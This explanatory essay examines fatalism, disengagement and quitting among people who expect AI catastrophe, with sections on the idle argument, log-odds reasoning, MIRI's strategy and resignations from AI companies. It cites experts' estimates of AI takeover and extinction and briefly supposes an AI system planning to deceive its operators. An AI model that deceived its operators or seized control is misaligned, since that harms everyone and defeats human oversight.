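# Fatalism, disengagement and reckless desperation among people who expect AI catastrophe

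## What it means to accept that AI catastrophe is likely

Some people who follow artificial intelligence closely have concluded that it will probably kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from humans. Either outcome would be an AI catastrophe, which people in the field often call "doom". Accepting that catastrophe is likely means believing it and no longer trying to argue oneself out of it. People can accept this without giving up, but they can also reason badly from it. Some become fatalists, who hold that the outcome will be the same whatever they do. Others quit useful work, live for present pleasure, abandon their savings and studies, or take desperate gambles that could do great harm. Each response rests on an argument that one can test without first settling how likely catastrophe is.

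### Who expects catastrophe, and how strongly

In November 2026, Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto organised by the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano helped invent the method of training AI models on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The journalist Paul Wells (2026) reported his definition of a takeover in *Driverless*. AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon after.

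A week later, in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the risk of AI takeover over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and at significantly more than 10% if developers press on at full speed. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, within a year if nobody slows down. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that his near-50% figure for three years applies only if the AI companies take no proactive steps. He was speaking as a private citizen. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he conceded that few people share his view that the companies should stop improving their training algorithms for now.

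When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, he accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's team working on the science of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want), replied publicly soon afterwards, on 9 September. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) quotes him as saying that he and his colleagues "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. When a BBC interviewer raised the figure with Hinton, he called it "not unreasonable".

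These numbers are not directly comparable, because some are for takeover and others for extinction, some cover a year and others a decade, and Christiano's higher figures assume that nobody slows down. A 10% risk also doesn't make catastrophe likely in the ordinary sense. Someone who took Hubinger's estimate as exactly 10% would have a survival probability, the chance they assign to humanity surviving, of 90% for the decade.

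Many researchers and critics reject such estimates. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argued in October 2026 that the AI industry has imposed the story of machines destroying humanity. He thinks critics should challenge this framing rather than argue over probabilities. He cites the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to how news outlets have decided who counts as an expert. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute has called Terminator scenarios a large distraction from real issues. Even if these critics are right, people who expect catastrophe still have to decide how to act on that belief.

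The belief appears common among the American public, at least in polls. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 US adults between 23 and 27 October 2025 how likely it was that "AI will destroy humanity". Twenty per cent said very likely and 34% somewhat likely, a total of 53% after rounding, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. In the same survey, 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. These shares add up to 124%, so at least about a quarter of respondents must have called both likely. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, but the overlap suggests that many respondents had no settled picture of AI's future.

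Another poll found this belief to be about half as common. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on 3,008 registered voters who answered in May and June 2026. Of these, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Roughly nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all the voters polled, left AI off that list.

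The figures rose after the September warnings, though the questions had also changed. In a POLITICO poll of 2,064 adults that month, according to SmarterArticles, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, but only 37% chose "significant" or "almost certain". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, though 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33% more about autonomous AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts concern at 61% among liberals, up from 42% in 2023, and at 44% among conservatives, whose concern has hardly changed. People can be concerned about a catastrophe without thinking it probable, and most of those who do think it probable seem not to organise their politics around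 it. Probably far fewer than 53% of people have accepted it in a way that reshapes their lives.

### Odds and log odds

People at the pessimistic end of the debate often talk in odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, or p/(1 − p). The log odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 2, they are measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the odds.

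Suppose someone gives humanity a 1% chance of survival. The odds are 1 to 99, or about 0.0101. A project that raises the chance to 2% brings the odds to 2 to 98, or about 0.0204. The odds have slightly more than doubled, so the project has added about 1.01 bits, although the probability has barely changed and humanity will still almost certainly die. The same arithmetic at other starting points gives quite different results:

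| Change in survival probability | Gain in percentage points | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% to 0.002% | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 1.01 |
| 50% to 51% | 1 | 0.06 |
| 50% to 66.7% | 16.7 | 1.00 |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 1.01 |

Plotting probability against log odds gives the logistic curve, an S shape that is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Log odds rise whenever probability rises, so both scales rank survival probabilities in the same order, but they measure the size of an improvement differently. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% saves as many lives in expectation as raising it from 50% to 51%, but it adds about eighteen times as many bits of log odds. Someone who puts the chance of survival very low and measures progress in bits can therefore see gains that are almost invisible in percentages.

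### Death with dignity

Eliezer Yudkowsky based a proposal about how to live on that property. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long worked on alignment, and is among the most pessimistic people in the field. On 1 April 2022 he published a post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". By then he had concluded that nobody, including MIRI, knew how to align an AI that could outthink its makers, and that if the more careful companies held back, a less careful one would go ahead a little later.

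Yudkowsky was trying to solve a problem of motivation. He wrote that humanity's chance of survival was so close to zero that doubling it would only take it "from 0% to 0%", and that it is hard to keep working for that. He suggested that people instead aim, "especially on an emotional level", to help humanity die with slightly more dignity than it otherwise would. One of his examples was research into the internal workings of AI models. The research might yield a warning that a system may be planning to deceive its operators, but the managers might find reasons to carry on, and everyone would die anyway. Yudkowsky still thought this a better end than one in which nobody had tried to look.

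Yudkowsky gave "dignity" a technical meaning. He measured it in humanity's log odds of survival, so a project that doubles a tiny chance of survival earns one bit. In the questions and answers that fill most of the post, an imagined reader takes the slogan in its most natural sense and asks whether dying with dignity means accepting certain death and no longer fighting a hopeless battle. Yudkowsky replies that this would do nothing for the log odds. People can ask themselves "Is this a dignified way to die?" as a shortcut, which should give the same answer as the long calculation. He used the question mainly to argue against clever schemes that depend on assuming the bad news is false, and against lies and other unethical acts meant to help humanity survive.

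He also had a strategic reason. He might be wrong about the problem in a way that favoured humanity, and the people best placed to take advantage of that would be those who had done serious work and stayed honest about their situation. Earning dignity and preparing for such a miracle are therefore much the same activity. He told readers not to count on the miracle, because surprises make a hard engineering problem harder at least as often as they make it easier.

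The date caused a lot of confusion. At the end of the post, the imagined reader asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!", calls it a preview of what he might need to say later, and advises the reader to choose what to believe by finding out what is true. Shortly before that, he mentions leaving an easy line of retreat for people who might panic, and the joke seems to be that line of retreat. The idea of dying with dignity was older than the post. In November 2021, according to *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity*, a compilation of quotations from MIRI's published conversations, he suggested that the way to prepare for a miracle nobody can foresee is to try to "die with more dignity on the mainline". By "mainline" he meant the course of events he thought most probable.

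A colleague at MIRI later explained in a comment that only the title and the final answer were jokes. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, both endorsed the comment. The colleague wrote that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, would not require its researchers to think in terms of death with dignity, and remained open to better news. He confirmed that the institute's research leadership leaned towards a very low chance of success, but opinion among the staff varied more. Five researchers who answered his survey a year earlier put the chance of disaster at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, though he acknowledged that five people were too few to represent the institute.

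### Playing to your outs

Many readers took the slogan as surrender despite its stated definition, and a popular reply to the post said it amounted to giving up on an emotional level. The AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish proposed a replacement in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He granted for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and that the right aim is to maximise the log odds of survival, but he disputed the mindset. He noted that a web search for "dying with dignity" brings up terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives, and said that this image did not motivate him to work harder.

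His alternative comes from card games, particularly *Magic: The Gathering*, where an "out" is a card that would let a losing player win if they drew it. A player who is far enough behind will almost always lose by limiting the damage and taking small gains, tempting as that is. They do better to work out which cards could still win them the game, or which cards the opponent might fail to draw, and to play so as to win if that happens. The player knows that defeat is likely but keeps looking for ways to win.

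For humanity, the outs are whatever routes to survival remain. Nobody has a list of them, the way a card player knows what is in the deck, so Ladish expected much of the work to be searching for them. He mentioned looking for alignment methods that might succeed, exceptionally talented researchers, and ways of governing AI that would give people more time. He saw that the phrase might tempt people to bet everything on something comforting but improbable, and he denied that it justifies crazy or violent plans.

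Ladish said that his strategy and Yudkowsky's are identical, so their disagreement is about psychology. Yudkowsky worried that people who need hope will start to deceive themselves. Ladish thought that people can stay hopeful while facing grim probabilities, and that many work better if they do. The evidence on both sides is mostly introspection, and Ladish allowed that the dignity framing may suit some people better than it suits him.

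### When a response counts as a failure

Bad news should change what people do, so a change in behavior doesn't prove that someone has made a mistake. A response to expected catastrophe is a failure if it doesn't follow from the person's own beliefs and values, or if it harms others without justification.

Judging whether someone responds consistently to a forecast means taking the forecast as given, so a researcher may be badly wrong about AI and still respond sensibly to what she believes. But if she puts the chance of survival at 30% and then resigns because "we are all dead anyway", she is acting as though the chance were zero. Consistency depends on her values as much as on her estimate. If she took the job for the salary and never felt any duty to reduce the risk, leaving is not inconsistent.

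Consistency is not enough, because a person can reason consistently from a terrible premise. Someone who is certain that sabotage would save the world, and who cares about nothing else, may be perfectly consistent. They still owe the people they would hurt a justification beyond their own certainty.

By this test, working less or changing one's plans can be reasonable. Yudkowsky wrote that he had fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, when survival looked about 50% likely, because effort changes the probability most around that level. Once he judged that humanity's chances had fallen to where effort changed them much less, he took some time off and tried a little less hard. Although he had proposed counting in bits, here he was reasoning in percentage points. His decision fits his belief that an hour of his work now raised the chance of survival by less than it once had, though still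 by more than nothing.

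## Fatalism: the step from "probably" to "nothing I do matters"

A fatalist might take time off, as Yudkowsky did, but the fatalist would believe that nobody's work changes humanity's chances. The argument behind that belief is more than two thousand years old, and the ancient philosophers who discussed it saw where it goes wrong.

### The idle argument

Cicero, in *De Fato*, a dialogue he wrote after the murder of Julius Caesar in 44 BC, used the example of a sick man. Philosophers called the argument "idle", he explained, because anyone who yielded to it would live "a life of absolute inaction". It has three premises and a conclusion:

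1. If you are fated to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. Either your recovery or your failure to recover is fated.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The mistake is in the words "whether or not you call a doctor". If you are fated to recover, you will recover, but it doesn't follow that you would recover without calling a doctor. Perhaps you will recover because you will call a doctor who knows the right medicine.

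Chrysippus, a Stoic of the third century BC, believed that everything happens by fate, and he answered the argument roughly as follows. Some facts are simple, while others depend on actions. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he will die that day whatever he does. But if Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, we can't add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman". Nor can we say that Milo will wrestle at Olympia with or without an opponent. Chrysippus called such events "condestinate", as Cicero's English translator puts it, meaning that they are fated together. So the sick man's call to the doctor is as much fated as his recovery.

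Cicero noticed that the argument can be made without the word "fate": if "you will recover" has been true from all eternity, then you will recover with or without a doctor. Few people now believe in fate, but many would grant that there is already a truth about how this century ends, so this version is more likely to tempt them. Chrysippus's answer still works, because if it was always true that you would recover, it may also always have been true that you would call the doctor and that the treatment would work.

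The sceptic Carneades disagreed with the Stoics, but he thought the idle argument was carelessly constructed and replaced it with a better attack on fate: if prior causes fix everything, then nothing is in our power, but something is in our power, so fate does not govern everything. *Alexander of Aphrodisias’ Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) concedes that many of the objections Alexander, a later follower of Aristotle, raised against the Stoics miss their target, but argues that one version of the idle argument succeeds. Both disputes are about whether the Stoics could consistently believe in universal fate and human choice. Carneades took it as obvious that some things are up to us, so he rejected universal fate rather than concluding that the sick should stay away from doctors. Someone who becomes a fatalist about AI instead accepts that the outcome is fixed and concludes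 that acting is pointless.

### From certainty to probability

The AI version of the argument is that if AI is going to kill everyone, it will do so whether or not I try to prevent it. If it isn't, we will survive whether or not I try. So nothing I do matters.

For this to work, AI catastrophe would have to be a simple fact in Chrysippus's sense, like the day of Socrates's death. The impact of an asteroid too large to deflect might qualify. AI catastrophe is a poor candidate because it can't happen unless people design the systems, pay for the computers and decide to run them, just as Milo can't wrestle without an opponent. Survival would probably depend on human actions too, such as finding a way to align AI systems or agreeing to stop in time.

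The AI version also starts from a weaker premise. In the ancient argument, the outcome is already settled, but a person who expects AI catastrophe believes only that it is likely. If she puts the probability at 95%, she thinks humanity has a one-in-twenty chance of surviving, and her estimate leaves open what would make the difference. If human effort might, she can't also say that humanity will die whatever anyone does.

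Many forecasts, including Christiano's near-50% figure, also depend on assumptions about what people will do. A forecaster who gives different numbers for different human choices is not a fatalist, and a listener who takes such a forecast to mean "we're doomed regardless" has ignored the assumptions behind it.

### Likely, small and zero

People who reason their way into fatalism often treat three claims as one: that catastrophe is likely, that their effect on it is small, and that their effect is zero. Each claim needs its own evidence and can be true without the one before it. A surgeon may expect a patient to die and still have more influence over the result than anyone else in the building. An airline passenger can be almost certain of landing safely and have no influence over the landing.

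The likelihood of catastrophe depends on things like the state of alignment research and the behavior of the AI companies, while the size of one person's effect depends on her skills, her position and how many others are doing the same work. That effect is small for nearly everyone, but it would be small even if AI were fairly safe.

The claim that one's effect is zero is much stronger. To establish it, a person would have to know that nothing she could do would change humanity's chances by even one part in a billion, and it's hard to see how anyone could know that. People usually reach this claim by rounding a small number down to zero, and Yudkowsky's "from 0% to 0%" joke depends on that rounding. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short summary of his argument, describes it as a common weakness that people who see no good chance of success often do nothing, when they could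 do whatever has the best chance. That sounds right, though the summary cites no study for it.

A more respectable argument for fatalism is that safety work may do as much harm as good. A piece of safety research might help a company control its models, but it might also help the company release more powerful models sooner. If a researcher thinks her work is as likely to lower the chance of survival as to raise it by the same amount, its expected effect is zero, and she has a good reason to drop it. But it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits and harms of everything else she could do also cancelled exactly.

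### What a small effect is worth

Suppose a project raises humanity's survival probability from 1% to 1.001%. That is an increase of 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. With 8 billion people alive, the project is worth

8,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 80,000 lives

in expectation, meaning on average over all the ways things could go. Almost certainly it will save nobody. There is a 1-in-100,000 chance that it makes the difference and saves everyone, and the average comes to 80,000. If a thousand people share the work equally, that is still 80 lives each.

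The starting point doesn't enter into the multiplication. *EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World*, a short post that credits the idea to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, compares fixed amounts of doom to sunk costs. Money that you have already spent is gone whichever option you choose, so it can't favour one option over another, and the same is true of whatever part of the risk you cannot affect. The post's advice to people who have just become much more pessimistic is to feel the blow and then carry on choosing whatever has the best expected results. ("EU" stands for expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability.)

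The post counts the people alive today and the far greater number who would live if humanity spread through the cosmos. It concludes that trying hard to save that future is worth about as much as saving one planet's civilisation, even if success is improbable. If that future held a million worlds, a one-in-a-million chance of securing it would be worth one world. Some people do not accept counting future people this way. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's 2022 post, one reader said that he would endure a year of torture to save ten planets' worth of people but not to bring them into existence, since failing to create people harms nobody. The figure of 80,000 does not depend on this dispute, because it counts only people alive today.

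A commenter on the post quoted Karl Popper's remark that optimism is a duty, because people who think the cause is hopeless don't try. Judging by the arithmetic, they could try anyway, since someone who puts survival at 1% can see that 80,000 lives are worth some effort without becoming more optimistic.

The sunk-cost comparison does leave something out. It holds once you know how much each option changes the probability, but a worse starting point usually makes those changes smaller. The project that moves survival from 1% to 1.001% adds about 0.0015 bits of log odds. If the same effort added the same number of bits at other starting points, it would achieve very different things:

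| Survival probability beforehand | Gain in percentage points | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.025 | about 2,000,000 |
| 1% | 0.001 | about 80,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.000001 | about 80 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000000001 | about 0.008 |

Real projects may not follow this pattern, because a given effort may not always add the same number of bits. But the pattern is a rough guide to how much pessimism should matter. If a person's estimate of survival drops from 50% to 1%, the same effort adds about one twenty-fifth as much to the chance of survival, which may be enough to change her plans. She would have to put survival at about one in a billion before an effort like this became practically worthless. The most pessimistic of the five MIRI researchers in the earlier survey still gave humanity a 2% chance.

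### Refusing the sacrifice

People may not be obliged to give up their careers even to save eighty thousand lives in expectation. *On expected utility, part 2* compares saving one life for certain with a 1% chance of saving a thousand. The gamble saves ten lives on average but will almost certainly save nobody. The essay argues that taking the gamble can be right, but also points out that expected utility theory only requires people's choices to be consistent with one another and doesn't tell them how much to value each outcome. Some philosophers would allow still more caution. Most people think it reasonable to take 30 units of some good for sure over a coin toss for 100 or nothing, though the toss yields 50 on average.

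The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy applied the objection to herself in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. In her view, utilitarianism, which counts everyone's welfare equally and aims for the largest total, is very far from what humans value. She would not accept a huge sacrifice, such as a year of torture, to raise the chance of a good future by "something astronomically small". She wrote that she might have given up alignment research altogether if she had shared Yudkowsky's apparent view of the odds, but she did not think they were that bad. In a later reply she said she would choose her own child over a network of distant civilisations that she would never hear from and that would never do the same for her.

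Someone can hold her position without treating small probabilities as zero. Suppose a woman's values are bounded, meaning that any outcome can matter to her only so much, and she cares about humanity's survival as much as about 10,000 good years of her own life. An action that raises the chance of survival by 1 in 100,000 is then worth a tenth of a year to her, or about five weeks. She would give up her holidays for it, but not a decade. If the action raised the chance by 1 in 1,000, it would be worth ten years to her, and she would have to reconsider giving up a decade.

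Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, replied that he would readily accept a year of torture to create ten planets' worth of thriving civilisations. He suspected that giving up appeals to people because they can't feel how enormous the stakes are. He agreed that hard work would obviously not be worth doing if it only raised humanity's chances from 1 to 5 in 10^(10^100), a number with more zeros than anyone could write down. But he thought a chance of 1 in 100 was "obviously way too high" for humanity to give up on its future.

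Bensinger is right about humanity, but Kosoy was talking about individuals. If the chance of survival is 1%, humanity as a whole may control most of that chance while any one researcher controls a tiny fraction of it. Humanity would be foolish to give up, but it doesn't follow that each person is obliged to endure a year of torture for her fraction. Bensinger also quoted an older passage in which Yudkowsky rejected arguments that multiply a tiny probability by a gigantic reward. Yudkowsky distinguished these from large efforts with a real chance of success, where each extra dollar or hour adds only a little to that chance. That is a good answer to people who want to ignore small contributions, but it won't persuade someone who has estimated her contribution correctly and still cares more about her own life and family than a utilitarian would.

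Stopping work is therefore consistent, and not fatalistic, when a person has compared her likely effect with what she gives up to do the work and found, by values she really holds, that she gives up more. One way to tell the difference is to consider an action that takes less time. The woman who values survival at 10,000 years of her life should spend ten minutes writing to a legislator if she thinks it raises the chance of survival by more than about 1 in 500 million. She should also return to work if someone shows her that it does more good than she thought. A fatalist has no reason to do either, since she believes that nothing would help. People may also stop work for entirely different reasons, such as exhaustion.

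### When everyone resigns

Suppose humanity's chance of survival would be 1% if nobody worked to improve it, and a thousand people each add 0.001 percentage points, raising it to 2%. One person leaving would hardly change it. But if they all leave because each thinks one person makes no difference, humanity loses half its chance of survival, or 80 million lives in expectation. They were right that each person's effect was small, but wrong to conclude that the thousand of them together had no effect.

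Resignation can also feed on itself. When people who think catastrophe is unavoidable stop objecting, companies and governments face less pressure to be careful. Catastrophe then becomes more likely, which seems to confirm that objecting was pointless. *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, by a former high school English teacher who joined the institute, warns that "apathy will be the death of us", using the word to mean both indifference and calm acceptance of whatever comes. The worry is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how much public resignation changes what AI companies do. Resignation might explain why so many voters who think AI extinction is likely leave AI off their top issues, but they may simply have given the question little thought.

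Anyone who worries that resignation makes catastrophe more likely has already rejected fatalism, because they believe the outcome depends on what people do.

Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, responded to alarming statements that people in the AI industry made that September, including the estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of destroying humanity. She advised readers not to panic but to ask what evidence a forecaster has, whether he has a conflict of interest, and who gains if people believe him. She wrote that predictions are "never facts". This advice is useful against resignation, because people who treat a forecast as a fact have no reason to work against it, but it is less useful for judging whether the forecast is sound. Someone with money in an AI company can be right about the danger, and the 10% estimate was never presented as a fact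 about what will happen.

*Down with AI doom* (Devlin, 2026) makes a similar case against giving in. Devlin, a professor of artificial intelligence and society at King's College London, objects to technological determinism, the idea that technology arrives and society then adapts to it. She argues that this makes change look inevitable when people with power have chosen it. In a survey for a report from the institute she leads, 70% of respondents said that avoiding AI would be difficult or impossible for them. One respondent pointed out that stopping using AI is different from stopping being exposed to it. Devlin admits that individual choices achieve little when employers and phone makers have already built AI into their products. She puts her hope in collective action, such as copyright lawsuits, marches against data centres, and the tens of thousands of people who have written to their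 members of parliament about access to private data.

Devlin is writing about the spread of AI through daily life, where partial victories are worth more than they are in preventing extinction. Protesters who keep a data centre away from their town's water supply have won something even if the company builds it elsewhere. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, it matters much less that most countries decided not to build one.

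### "Someone will build it anyway"

Competition makes that kind of general restraint hard. Sinha (2026) reports in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that President Trump told world leaders at the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". A government that believes this will not stop just because its citizens have doubts, and a company that stops alone may lose its investors and best engineers to a rival. People who expect catastrophe often agree. Yudkowsky guessed in 2022 that restraint by the more careful companies would delay catastrophe by perhaps a year. Devlin is right that people choose to build these systems, but each chooses under pressure from the others, and none can choose for everyone.

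Developers can use this pressure as an excuse. They may say that if they don't build superintelligence, someone else will, so their building it makes no difference. This is the idle argument again, applied to a company instead of the sick man.

The word "anyway" leaves open the question of when. If the difference is a year, as Yudkowsky guesses, everyone on Earth gets one more year of life. That is roughly 8 billion years in total, or 100 million lifetimes of 80 years, even if everyone dies at the end of it. The extra year would also give researchers time to find something that works. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely might fairly reply that delay also postpones the benefits of AI, such as new medicines, but a developer who thinks the technology will probably kill everyone can't make that argument.

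The managers in Yudkowsky's example of an ignored warning make a similar excuse. They carry on partly because rivals are close behind and partly because they think nobody can do anything anyway if the gloomy predictions are true, even though they could shut the project down.

Whether someone else will build superintelligence also depends partly on the company claiming that they will, since two companies may each be hurrying because the other is. If both would prefer that neither raced, and race only for fear of being left behind, a reliable way to check on each other might be enough to stop them. If each would race even knowing the other had stopped, they would need an authority able to punish whoever broke the agreement. Trump's remark suggests this harder case, since he sees a prize for whoever gets there first. But there would be no prize if superintelligence would escape its builder's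 control. Governments that came to believe this would have less reason to race, unless they also concluded that racing was unavoidable.

An agreement would still be difficult. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, critics of a ban on dangerous AI research argued that such research would be hard to define in law, that companies would look for ways around the ban, and that governments could not verify one another's compliance without intrusive inspections. A defender answered that if dangerous projects cost more than a billion dollars each, there might be fewer than twenty companies in the Western world to watch. That estimate leaves out China and any method that makes the work much cheaper. But a developer who appeals to inevitability has to show that restraint is impossible, and these obstacles, though serious, only make it difficult.

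A developer might instead argue that the world is safer with a careful company at the front than with a careless one. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects to technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Their care matters only if the outcome can still be changed, and in that case other choices might change it too, including slowing down or pressing for limits that bind every company. A company that defends itself this way has to show that its caution raises humanity's chance of survival by more than its presence in the race lowers it.

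## Quitting and withdrawal from useful work

An employee of an AI company can also ask whether her own work there raises humanity's chance of survival more than it lowers it. If it doesn't, she has a good reason to leave. But people who expect AI catastrophe also stop working because they are worn out, want to protest, or have lost heart, and their colleagues can't tell the reason from their absence alone.

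Withdrawal is worrying when a person has lost heart, because she gives up work she still has reason to think useful and puts nothing in its place. Other people leave to rest and mean to come back, move to a job where they may expect to do more good, or quit in protest, hoping to put pressure on the people who stay. These motives can mix, and a worn-out employee may prefer to call her exit a protest. Her actions over the following months are better evidence of her motives than her resignation letter.

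### Rest, and a change of plan

When Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he was "trying a little less hard", he was resting. He said he had always understood that he couldn't keep up his earlier pace, and that after so much work he could be a little kind to himself. He still thought further effort was worth something because, in his view, anyone who fights slightly longer dies with slightly more dignity.

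Yudkowsky hadn't stopped a year later either. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, from 2023, one of the two podcasters read him a line from a colleague at MIRI, "We've given up hope, but not the fight." Yudkowsky asked what else there was to do. He said that people who have no good ideas should pursue their mediocre ones until the world ends. He compared the remaining hope to that of a patient with stage-four cancer whose body might suddenly rally, and said that this hope was all he was pursuing.

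Part of his reason for resting could mislead other people, though. Saving one's strength until the odds are closer to even makes sense for someone who expects that to happen. But a person who thinks the odds will only get worse will never find the right time to return, so her rest becomes permanent without her deciding to quit. She would do well to decide beforehand on a date or an event, such as the opening of treaty talks, that would bring her back.

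MIRI changed direction more sharply. The institute had begun a large push on new alignment research in 2017, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that it had "largely failed". The institute regrouped, and early in 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Bourgon explained that the institute had lost hope of finding a technical solution in time, and that politicians and the public had taken the warnings more seriously than it expected. He recalled that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened a forum in the US Senate by asking those present for their probability of doomsday.

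Bourgon thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but he knew of no plan that was more likely to. One colleague dissented in a footnote to the announcement, arguing that MIRI had more to contribute through research in the medium and long term. A reader predicted that the institute would gain little political influence and would put people off technical work. If that reader was right, MIRI made a mistake, but it was still looking for the most useful thing to do, and people who had become pessimistic about one plan went to work on another.

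A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2022 post described what happens to people who can't make that kind of change, using the example of someone who decides early in life to build a time machine because the benefits would be immense. The evidence against the project piles up, but she carries on because she feels the stakes are too high to give in to gloom. Refusing ever to quit can waste as much effort as quitting too soon, since she might invent something that works if she could bear to give up on time travel.

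### Leaving an AI company

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic in protest. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of data. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and was leaving the industry. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak to withstand the pressure on the people doing it, though he did not call it fake. He also said private companies should not decide by themselves to develop AI this powerful.

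The whistleblower in Mills (2026), *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, had been at Anthropic for only four months, and employees must stay six before their shares vest. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain by inflating Anthropic's valuation. Giving up the shares makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing, although he still had equity in OpenAI. His post announcing the resignation had more than 115 million views within about a day. Few employees could have reached so many people by objecting in a meeting, but the view count doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

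Coxon was helping to make models more capable, and he thought that the race to do so endangered everyone, so by his own beliefs he was not abandoning useful work. Hubinger agreed with him about the danger but stayed at Anthropic to work on alignment. Both choices can be consistent with that belief, because Hubinger's work was meant to make the models safe.

Someone who quits in protest gives up her view from inside the company as well as her salary. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that a company under pressure to race would cut corners later, but if it does, he won't be there to notice. An employee who waits for proof, though, may get it too late to be useful, and once her shares vest she may find it harder to criticise the company freely.

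A month later Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged other employees to leave and put their skills to better use. Bengio (2026), in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, addressed an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He conceded that employees have real reasons to stay, above all that they have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

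Whether he is right about a particular employee depends on two effects that are hard to measure. Suppose a safety researcher raises humanity's chance of survival by 3 in a million by making her company's models less dangerous, but lowers it by 2 in a million by helping the company release stronger models sooner. Her net contribution is 1 in a million, so she should move to a nonprofit if she could add 2 in a million there, even though her research would achieve less. But if she speeds up the company's releases only slightly, lowering the chance by 0.5 in a million, her net contribution is 2.5 in a million and she should stay.

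A safety team can prevent a particular disaster without slowing the race, so Bengio's point that safety teams are not slowing it enough doesn't settle whether their members should quit. And if everyone who worries about catastrophe resigns, the companies will still train their models, but with staff who worry less.

Bengio also has an interest in the answer, because he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design. He told his readers that it lacks "time, and people like you". The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He was hopeful, writing that he had never been more confident of a path to AI that stays under human control.

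He wrote that for years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe that the work he loved did no harm. An exhausted employee can also convince herself that her work is harmful because she wants to stop.

People can also disengage without quitting their jobs. Bengio quoted an interview in which Coxon described "this atmosphere of almost resignation" among his former colleagues. They had accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own part of it safe, even if they thought there was a decent chance of everything spiralling out of control. These employees are fatalistic about the race but not about their own projects. That could be reasonable for one person, who may have no influence over the race, but thousands of skilled employees whom the companies would struggle to replace could influence it if they acted together.

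Yudkowsky complained in 2023 of something worse, which he called pretend work. He said that people arrive desperate to help, receive a grant, and then choose problems on which they can show the funder some progress. If he is right, the number of people working on AI safety overstates how much useful work is being done, and some of those who quit were doing little of it.

### Turner's case against going home

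In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against giving up alignment work in despair. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that humanity had ten years left and would very probably fail to solve alignment. Many people would find it natural to spend those years with family and friends, doing whatever job they liked. Turner thought this an awful plan for those already working on the problem, since if a lucky break came, nobody could use it "because we all went home".

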